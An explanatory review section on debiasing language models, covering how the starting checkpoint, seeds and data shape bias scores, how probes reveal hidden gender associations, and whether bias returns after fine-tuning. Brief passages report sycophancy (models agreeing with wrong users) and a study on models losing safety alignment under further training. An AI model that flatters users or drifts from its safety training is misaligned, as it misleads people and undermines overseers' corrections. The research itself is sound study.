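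Measured this way, CDA had its largest effect on RoBERTa, the most biased model, and almost none on ALBERT. Dropout is itself a treatment, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CDA, but it shows how much a missing control can distort a ranking of models.

Debiasing can also make a nearly neutral checkpoint worse. On the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is neutral, Self-Debias moved ALBERT from 48.1 to 45.0, further from neutral. It moved BERT from 57.3 to 52.3, which is closer. A technique that always moves the score in the same direction will look harmful on a nearly neutral model even though it looks good on a biased one.

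### Pre-training seeds

The pre-training seed changes overall scores only a little. Yahia and colleagues scored ten versions of Pythia. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. On StereoSet, they ranged from 56.6 to 59.5, with a standard deviation of 0.84.

Even this small spread matters when a team compares two individual models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two untreated models that differ only in their seed will score within 3.4 points of each other on CrowS-Pairs 95% of the time. An improvement of 2 or 3 points over a model with a different seed is therefore weak evidence that a treatment works. Comparing each treated model with its own starting checkpoint avoids most of this problem.

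Scores for single types of bias can vary much more. On physical appearance, the ten models ranged from 45.8 to 65.3, a difference of 19.4 points, but this is only 14 of the 72 pairs that CrowS-Pairs has for this type. If ten models each had an independent 57% chance of favouring the stereotype on every pair (the models' average), their scores would typically span about 18 points. The result is therefore no evidence that bias about appearance is especially sensitive to the seed, but it does show that a debiasing claim based on so few pairs needs several seeds. On gender, with 320 pairs, the range was only 4.4 points.

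Choosing a seed with a low score is not a good alternative to debiasing, because the seed closest to 50 on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the order of the seeds changed during training. The type of score also matters, since r on Winogender varied from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the BERT copies in MultiBERTs.

### Pre-training data

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 DataDecide models, each with one billion parameters, that differed only in their training text. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8, with a standard deviation of 1.77. Each corpus had only one model, so some of this spread comes from differences between seeds. If seeds matter as much for these models as for the smaller Pythia ones, where the standard deviation was 1.21, they account for nearly half of the variance (1.21² / 1.77² = 0.47).

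Filtering for quality had uneven effects. One filter keeps the 10% of documents that a classifier rates highest. The researchers also tested models trained on text from a filter that favours educational pages. DCLM-Baseline and Falcon+CC are large collections of web text.

| Corpus and filter | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% for quality | 59.8 | 63.7 |
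| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% for quality | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% for educational value | 52.0 | 60.0 |

The same quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for the other. The drop is well within the normal difference between two seeds, and the rise is only just outside it, so the filter may not have opposite effects on the two corpora. The 7.2-point drop with the educational filter is harder to attribute to chance.

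Other changes to the text had no simple effect. Removing Reddit posts brought gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. When the researchers mixed DCLM-Baseline with another corpus, Dolma, the StereoSet score was highest with 75% DCLM-Baseline rather than with either corpus alone.

This variation in starting values limits how much a treatment can improve the score. On CrowS-Pairs, the model trained on the most educational text could improve by only 2 points before it passed 50, while the model trained on unfiltered DCLM-Baseline could improve by 9. A fairness loss that brought both models to 50 would seem more than four times as effective on the second.

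### Length of pre-training

A checkpoint from late in pre-training may respond differently to fine-tuning even if its bias score has stopped changing. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, from the first OLMo generation, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pre-training. After fine-tuning on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one with 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on questions about science and common sense, performing about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pre-training.

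The checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, giving each model a complete learning-rate schedule. They then changed the weights, either by adding random noise or by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. For a weight change of a given size, perplexity on ordinary web text rose more in models pre-trained on more tokens.

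At first, the benefits of more pre-training outweigh this increasing sensitivity, so the model is still better after fine-tuning. Beyond some point, more pre-training makes the fine-tuned model worse. That point comes earlier with a higher learning rate. A lower rate protects the model but also limits what it can learn from the fine-tuning data.

The decline did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They had been trained on only about a seventh as many tokens per parameter as the small model, so the decline might appear with more training, but the study does not show that it would.

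The study does not test fairness, so it gives no direct evidence about whether bias becomes harder or easier to remove at later checkpoints. It does suggest that a fairness loss will damage language ability more when applied to a later checkpoint, adding to the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause. A fragile model might even show a larger drop in its stereotype score, because the score drifts toward 50 as a model loses language ability. A team that compares checkpoints should therefore choose the learning rate separately for each one and report language ability beside the bias score.

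### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Ordinary post-training changes most bias scores only slightly, so a base model and its instruction-tuned version might respond similarly to debiasing. Few studies have applied the same method to both. Liu, Liu and colleagues did so with BiasUnlearn, which makes stereotyped sentences from StereoSet less likely and anti-stereotyped ones more likely. When the score for one type of bias falls below 50, the method swaps the two sets of sentences and continues training. The table gives overall StereoSet scores on held-out items.

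| Model | Start | After BiasUnlearn | Change | With the base model's debiasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 65.2 | 49.9 | −15.3 | – |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 65.2 | 49.2 | −16.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 67.7 | 51.7 | −16.0 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 66.0 | 48.4 | −17.6 | 50.8 |

The two versions of each model gave similar results, and every model's language modelling score fell by less than 1.5 points. But the method moves every model toward a bias score of 50, so the size of the drop in bias score mostly reflects where the model started. It does not show whether one version is harder to debias than the other.

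The last column is more informative about resistance because both versions of each model received the same change. BiasUnlearn trains a small set of added weights, and Liu, Liu and colleagues loaded the ones learned on each base model into its instruction-tuned version. In Mistral, these weights lowered the score by 15.3 points in the base model and 11.6 in the instruction-tuned one. In Llama, the drops were 16.0 and 15.3. The weights were somewhat less effective in the instruction-tuned versions, which they were not trained for.

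Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's bias is set during pre-training and that later versions of a debiased base model will also be "essentially unbiased". The transfer of debiasing weights between the base and instruction-tuned versions supports the idea that the two encode bias in similar ways. But the team added the weights after instruction tuning, so the result does not show that a debiased base model would stay unbiased through that stage.

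The same paper shows that a method behaves differently when it has no target. For comparison, the team trained four base models on the anti-stereotyped sentences alone. It calls this method CDA, and it resembles the one-sided version. The table shows scores for gender.

| Base model | Start | After CDA | Drop with CDA | After BiasUnlearn | Drop with BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 65.3 | 67.1 | −1.8 (a rise) | 53.9 | 11.4 |
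| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 | 63.7 | 1.9 | 52.4 | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 52.0 | 17.9 | 51.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 69.1 | 6.2 | 54.7 | 20.6 |

BiasUnlearn lowers a model's score more when the starting score is higher, as in a long run of the toy model. CDA doesn't show this pattern, since it lowered Mistral's score almost three times as far as Llama's, although Llama was more biased at the start. The two GPT-2 models started with nearly the same score, and their scores then moved in opposite directions, but changes of less than 2 points on a few hundred items could be noise.

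Evidence on a different kind of bias is consistent with the BiasUnlearn results. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines errors caused by a misleading cue in the prompt, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Subtracting a direction associated with the bias from the model's activations corrected 7% to 20% of these errors in instruction-tuned models from five families, and 5.5% in the one base model. Among the instruction-tuned models, the effect was largest in those with the most bias to begin with. These biases are not demographic, and a single base model is too little to establish a general difference between base and instruction-tuned models.

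For each model, the researchers chose the intervention strength that gave the highest average correction while keeping at least 90% of correct answers. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) also adjusted their method to each model, searching 240 combinations of settings for each one. They debiased seven models, including the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, by adding a learned change to the weights.

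Choosing the settings separately for each model shows what a method can achieve on that model, while keeping them fixed shows how much the models differ in their response. Both experiments are reasonable, but their results are not comparable, so a paper should state which one it reports.

### How to report an effect

A useful report gives the starting score, the treated score and the score of an untreated control for every checkpoint. From these, readers can calculate both the absolute effect (control minus treated) and the relative one. For a score with 50 as neutral, the relative effect should be a share of the distance from 50:

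share removed = (control − treated) / (control − 50)

A drop from 60 to 55 lowers the score by only 8% but halves the measured bias, which is the score's distance from 50. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Starting point | Before | Treated | Control | Change from start | Absolute effect | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 66 | 58 | 64 | −8 | 6 | 43% |
| Checkpoint B | 56 | 53 | 56 | −3 | 3 | 50% |
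| Random weights | – | 55 | 62 | – | 7 | 58% |

The treatment worked nearly three times as well on checkpoint A as on checkpoint B when judged by the change from the start, but slightly better on B when judged by the share removed. Both figures are correct, but if a paper gives only one of them, how good the method looks depends on the choice of checkpoint. The share becomes unreliable when the control is already close to 50, because a change of one point can then be half of the distance to 50. Calculating the share also assumes that 50 is neutral for the test.

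Results should include the scores themselves as well as their distances from 50. When Meade and colleagues applied SentenceDebias to RoBERTa, its religion score on CrowS-Pairs went from 60.0 to 41.0. The score moved by 19 points and ended on the other side of neutral, but its distance from 50 shrank by only one point, so the distance alone would suggest that the treatment did almost nothing.

The starting point has more influence on the results of short runs, so the report should also show scores at several points during the debiasing run. If the gap between the treated and control scores is still growing at the end, the final figure depends on when the team stopped as well as on how well the method works.

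When methods are tested on several checkpoints, a table of individual results is better than an average. Drechsel and Herbold found that methods performed inconsistently across models, so they ranked the methods on each model and averaged the ranks. The average ranks show which methods tend to do well but not how large the improvements are, and a high rank on a nearly neutral model counts as much as a high rank on a heavily biased one.

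A team that can treat only two checkpoints will probably learn more from two model families than from two seeds of the same model. In Meade and colleagues' results, CDA reduced gender bias in RoBERTa but increased it in GPT-2.

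## Checking whether the bias is gone and whether it returns

A model that gets a low bias score straight after debiasing may still contain a stereotype in a form that the test misses, or it may relearn the stereotype when someone later fine-tunes it for a task. The two problems need separate checks, because a model can pass one and fail the other.

### How debiasing can hide a bias

The worry about hidden bias comes from research on word vectors, which measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector extends along a gender direction.

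Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods that greatly reduce this number for neutral words. One deletes the part of finished vectors that lies along the gender direction. The other trains vectors from scratch with an altered loss that pushes gender information into a single coordinate, which users can then drop.

Researchers took the words that were most biased without debiasing and tried to recover each word's original leaning from its debiased vector. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

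| Test | Finished vectors, unedited | Finished vectors, edited | Trained from scratch, ordinary loss | Trained from scratch, altered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Train a classifier on 1,000 words, test it on 4,000 others | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Debiasing had barely changed the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV-screening program trained on biased past decisions could therefore learn to favour words common in men's CVs, even if none of those words is explicitly gendered.

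Training from scratch also left gender bias in the vectors. The clustering test detected less of it than in the vectors debiased after training, but the classifier detected more. The two sets of vectors also came from different embedding methods, so the table can't show which starting point is better. Gonen and Goldberg favour intervening during training in principle. They attribute the remaining bias to both methods' reliance on a single gender direction.

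### Probing a language model

Probing applies the same idea to a current language model, by training a small classifier to recover group information from the model's internal states:

1. Freeze the model and run labelled texts through it, such as biographies marked with the person's gender.
2. Save the model's internal representation of each text at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the representation.
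4. Test the classifier on texts that it has not seen.
5. Repeat the procedure with the untreated model and with a copy that has random weights.

The random copy is necessary because a classifier can do well even on the output of an untrained network. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how hard it was for the classifier to extract the information. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore used minimum description length probing, which gives a representation a better score if the classifier can learn from it with few examples.

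For example, sending the gender labels of 1,000 biographies one by one to someone who already has the representations takes 1 bit per label, or 1,000 bits. If a classifier is trained on the first few labels, each later label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. If the first 10 labels take 1 bit each and p is 0.95 for the rest, the remaining 990 take 0.074 bits each and the total is about 83 bits. The score, called compression, is 1,000 / 83, or about 12. A higher score means that gender is easier to recover.

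On this score, CDA during pre-training did much better than CDA applied afterwards. But compression exaggerates differences between classifiers that are almost always right. The untreated model's score of 23.1 means that the classifier typically gave the correct gender a probability of about 97%. The score of 12.0 after CDA during pre-training still means about 94%, so gender was easy to recover even after the better treatment.

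Some treatments made gender information easier for a probe to extract. Raising dropout after pre-training increased compression, which measures this ease of extraction, from 23.5 to 24.6 in the smaller BERT, even though the model's scores on three bias benchmarks improved. In every model tested, gender information was strongest in the final layer and weaker in the middle ones, so a probe of a single middle layer could miss most of it.

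### Gender information is not the same as unfairness

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a model as biased if a probe can extract gender from it much more easily than from a copy with random weights. For most purposes this is too strict, since a model needs gender information to choose the right pronouns. Webster and colleagues say that gender information could also make a model fairer. Biographies may describe women and men in the same job differently, and a model that accounts for this could identify both groups' occupations equally well.

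Probing for the stereotype is more useful. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell words like "she" and "woman" from words like "he" and "man", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". These stereotyped words appeared only in sentences without gendered words, so any gender the classifier found had to come from the model's associations. As a control, they split the stereotyped words into two random groups 100 times. If the classifier's predictions match the stereotypes much better than the random groups, the stereotype is still in the model.

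They examined three debiasing methods, including the CDA training from scratch by Webster and colleagues. They concluded that such methods can hide gender bias without resolving it, and that none of the three consistently reduced bias in two later classification tasks.

Each method could also hide bias on some measures but not on others. A loss that separates neutral words from a gender direction greatly improved scores on a test based on distances between vectors, but worsened scores on one based on word probabilities. SentenceDebias had the opposite effect. A team should therefore use at least one measure that works differently from its debiasing method, such as a test of word probabilities if the method changes vectors.

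Even a stereotype probe only shows that an association is available to the model. The team has to test the model's decisions to find out whether the association affects them.

### Evidence that the treatment lasts

The second check applies whenever someone trains the debiased model further. Ordinary post-training leaves most bias from pre-training in place, but studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether the effect of debiasing is equally durable.

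Webster and colleagues tracked the public, dropout and CDA versions of the large BERT while each learned to rate sentence similarity from a few thousand sentence pairs. During this training, the models' ratings became more closely correlated with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation rose most in the public model, less in the dropout model, and least in the CDA model.

This test suits CDA well because it relies on the same gendered words that CDA swapped. On a more realistic task, predicting people's occupations from their online biographies, the treatments did not help. The measure was the slope of the accuracy gap between women and men against each occupation's share of women. This slope was 0.29 for the public model, 0.29 with dropout and 0.32 with CDA. The result was similar in ALBERT, though Webster and colleagues warn that the dataset has unreliable labels.

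Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, debiased RoBERTa during an earlier round of fine-tuning. In the hate-speech experiments, they used this loss:

L = L_task + α · Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is how much the prediction for text x changes when the group word w, such as "Muslim", is removed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For the other tasks in the table below, the researchers trained the model so that a second classifier could not recover dialect or gender from the model's representations. They then replaced the part of the model that made the decisions with a new one and fine-tuned the whole model on other data without debiasing.

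The false-positive gap in the table measures how unevenly a classifier flags harmless sentences as hate speech, depending on which group they mention. Gab and Stormfront are sites known for extremist posts.

| Later task and bias measure | No earlier task | Earlier task, no debiasing | Earlier task, with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab, after other Gab posts: false-positive gap | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
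| Hate speech on Gab, after Stormfront: false-positive gap | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, after Gab: false-positive gap | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Toxicity, after another toxicity dataset: % of African American English tweets correctly passed as harmless | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| Coreference, after predicting occupations: WinoBias gap | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the effects of debiasing transfer, but the evidence is more mixed when compared with the middle column, which is the proper control. When the later data came from the same source, debiasing accounted for 7.7 points of the improvement, far more than the variation between runs. When the model moved from Stormfront to Gab, the extra training alone accounted for 6.0 of the 7.8 points, and the remaining 1.8 points are smaller than the variation between runs (3.3). In coreference, the earlier occupation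 task added more bias than the debiasing removed, so the team would have done better to skip that task.

Debiasing directly on the later hate-speech task also worked better, with gaps of 4.2 on Gab and 3.8 on Stormfront. But if the model is debiased earlier, whoever fine-tunes it for the later task doesn't need a list of group words or demographic labels.

Jin and colleagues also examined why the effect lasts. In the debiased model, the group words had little influence on the predictions, and small changes to the weights barely changed that influence, so the first steps of later fine-tuning were unlikely to restore it. Freezing the debiased weights did not reliably preserve the effect. It narrowed the gap on Gab from 12.2 to 7.8, but in the toxicity task the share of tweets correctly classified as harmless fell from 81.2% to 64.8%.

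### Evidence that the task data matters more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, changed RoBERTa before fine-tuning and measured how much the change affected the finished classifier. They used two large datasets: over 400,000 biographies, with the pronouns removed, and just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, labelled as toxic or not. For the biographies, they measured the following ratio for each occupation:

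TPR ratio = TPR(she/her) / TPR(he/him)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly. A TPR ratio of 1 means the classifier does equally well for both groups.

The team added random noise to the model's word vectors, applied SentenceDebias at various strengths, or replaced all the weights with random ones. SentenceDebias reduced the model's own preference for one pronoun over another, but the classifier still identified male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. RoBERTa with random weights had no bias from pre-training, yet it ended up with almost the same pattern across occupations as the pre-trained model (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies alone were enough to produce the bias. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.64.

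A regression supported the same conclusion. When women's share of the biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the TPR ratio was 6.5% higher. A change in pronoun preference as large as the one SentenceDebias produced for nurses was associated with a difference of only 0.5% in the TPR ratio. The regression probably understates the pre-trained model's influence, because noise in the measure of bias makes its effect look smaller. The experiment with random weights is stronger evidence because it does not have this weakness.

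Tokpo and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the pronoun test is unsuitable for judging SentenceDebias, because the method edits a model's output and leaves its inner layers unchanged. If SentenceDebias never really changed the model's associations, its failure to improve the classifier is weak evidence about CDA or a fairness loss, both of which retrain the model.

Steed and colleagues also found one case in which residual bias from pre-training clearly affected a classifier's decisions. When they removed every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the toxicity data, the original pattern of bias disappeared in the model with random weights but hardly changed in the pre-trained model (a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern before removal). Their pre-trained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and they suggest it would do so even if the word never appeared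 in the task data.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with the smaller BERT and tried harder to clean the biographies. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation had no effect, as Steed and colleagues had also found. Baksi and colleagues then searched BERT's representations for words close to "he" and "she" and deleted the 75 most relevant ones from the biographies, which reduced the pre-trained model's bias for every occupation. They claim in the abstract that "even slight changes" in how often words occur together have a significant effect, but their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that deleting words that indirectly reveal gender helps and rebalancing does not.

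### How much of the bias comes back

Measuring the same model before and after it learns a task shows how much bias returns. In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the smaller BERT with CDA, which brought its StereoSet score to 53.2. Fine-tuning it on three tasks then raised the score to between 54.5 and 54.9. Untreated BERT scored about 60 on gender in other studies, so the task training undid roughly a fifth to a quarter of the improvement.

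In tests with 100 to 10,000 training examples for the task, less bias came back when there were fewer examples. From these results, the team proposes that if the task data is biased, the debiased model's score is roughly the lowest that any model fine-tuned from it can reach. They present this as an observation, not a proof.

The debiased model was also somewhat less biased on the tasks, but less accurate. When predicting occupations from 20,000 biographies, it had a bias score of 0.013 and an accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 0.018 and 72.2% for an untreated model. With 25 passes of CDA instead of 150, the bias score was 0.015 and accuracy was 70.8%, which means that much of the lost accuracy came from excessive debiasing.

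Liu, Afshari and colleagues attribute the return of bias to forgetting, since learning a task can erase the debiasing just as debiasing can erase language ability. Their remedy, which resembles elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes during task training to the parts of the attention layers that debiasing had improved. This lowered the occupation bias score further, to 0.003, with an accuracy of 66.1%.

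### Why the findings differ

| Study | Change before the task | Task data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues | CDA from scratch, or further training with dropout | A few thousand sentence pairs | Less bias relearned, especially with CDA |
| Webster and colleagues | The same models | Biographies | No improvement |
| Jin and colleagues | Debiasing during an earlier fine-tuning | Hate speech, toxicity, coreference | Clear gain on the same kind of data, small or no gain elsewhere |
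| Steed and colleagues | Noise, SentenceDebias or random weights | 400,000 biographies, 130,000 comments | Little change |
| Liu, Afshari and colleagues | CDA fine-tuning | Up to 20,000 examples in two of the tasks | Bias partly returned |

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. On the biographies, Webster and colleagues and Steed and colleagues both found that changing the model beforehand did not help. Webster and colleagues' positive result comes from a task with far less data, which probably also contained fewer associations between gender and occupation for the model to relearn. Liu, Afshari and colleagues found a benefit on biographies, but they used only about a twentieth as many biographies.

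The bias measures differ too. A similarity test built from templates can show a large improvement because it isolates one association, while a classifier of real biographies can draw on hobbies, employers, style and many other clues to gender. Each study also changed the model in a different way, and only Webster and colleagues included a model trained from scratch with debiasing.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give another reason why earlier debiasing may have little effect. When they fine-tuned models on the biographies, gender became much harder to recover from the final layers, sometimes harder than from an untrained copy of the model. They suggest that much of the bias is then in the newly added classification layer, which debiasing the original model cannot change.

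All these models are small by current standards, and in almost all the tasks they output a label or a score. The results may not hold for large models that generate text.

### Whether models drift back toward pre-training

A more general theory holds that models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data as well as its limited size allows. The best strategy for such a program is to favour the largest dataset. When new data arrives, the fit to each older dataset therefore worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

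size of dataset × change in fit ≈ constant

If the pre-training data is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, a little further training will damage the effect of fine-tuning about 1,000 times as fast as it damages the effect of pre-training. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The theory assumes that a model learns from all the data as one pool, but in real training, fine-tuning comes after pre-training. Suppose the pre-training data contained a million sentences about doctors, 80% of them with "he", and debiasing added 1,000 balanced ones. A model fitted to the pool would still predict "he" 79.97% of the time, so debiasing would barely work. In practice, fine-tuning on small datasets can change a model's predictions a lot. The theory may describe a real tendency, but its ratios should not be taken literally.

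Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The models trained on the largest number of positive or safe examples lost that behaviour fastest at first, then more slowly. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and models with more pre-training data.

These results are consistent with elasticity, but they may also arise partly because a model further from its new target usually moves toward it faster, wherever it began. The second stage also trained the models to do the opposite of what they learned in the first, which training for an ordinary task rarely does.

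Ji and colleagues tested instruction-following, truthfulness, safety and the tone of film reviews, but not social bias. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples, but it too deals with safety. Elasticity would predict the partial return of bias that Liu, Afshari and colleagues measured, but stereotypes in the task data could equally have caused it.

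A clearer test would be to train a debiased model further on data with no stereotypes. If its bias still rose, the cause would have to be something left over from pre-training. The same test could compare fine-tuning with training from scratch, since a model trained from scratch on balanced text has no earlier, more biased state to return to. If elasticity applies to social bias, that model should stay less biased after the further training than one debiased by fine-tuning. The sentence similarity results from Webster and colleagues suggest the same, but their two debiased models differed in method as well as starting point.

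### What would count as removal

The strictest reasonable standard is that the debiased model behaves like one that never learned the bias. This has three parts:

1. A stereotype probe does no better on the real groups of words than on random ones, including words that the debiasing did not cover.
2. After fitting to task data without the stereotype, the model is no more biased than a model with random weights fitted to the same data.
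3. When the model trains on a small amount of biased text, it does not pick up the stereotype faster than a model trained from scratch on balanced text.

The third part matters because a model that relearns a bias unusually quickly probably still had some trace of it. None of the studies above shows that a method meets all three.

A practical test for most teams is to run the probe and then train three models on the same task data: the debiased model, the original model and a copy with random weights. The random-weight copy shows how much bias the task data can produce by itself. If the debiased and original models end up equally biased, the debiasing made no difference to bias on this task, regardless of the probe result.

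| Stereotype probe | Bias after fitting to the task | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Low | This is good evidence of removal, but only for the groups and tasks tested. |
| Near chance | High | The task data probably supplied the bias. If the random-weights copy is biased too, clean the task data. |
| Well above chance | Low | The association is still in the model, but this task does not bring it out. Test again before using the model for another task. |
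| Well above chance | High | If the random-weights copy is much less biased, the debiasing probably hid the bias. If it is about as biased, the task data may be responsible, and both need treatment. |

Someone who uses a model through an API cannot probe its internal states or fit a copy with random weights. The closest substitute is to test whether the model's decisions change with cues the developer may not have covered, such as dialect, names or hobbies, and to repeat the test after any fine-tuning.
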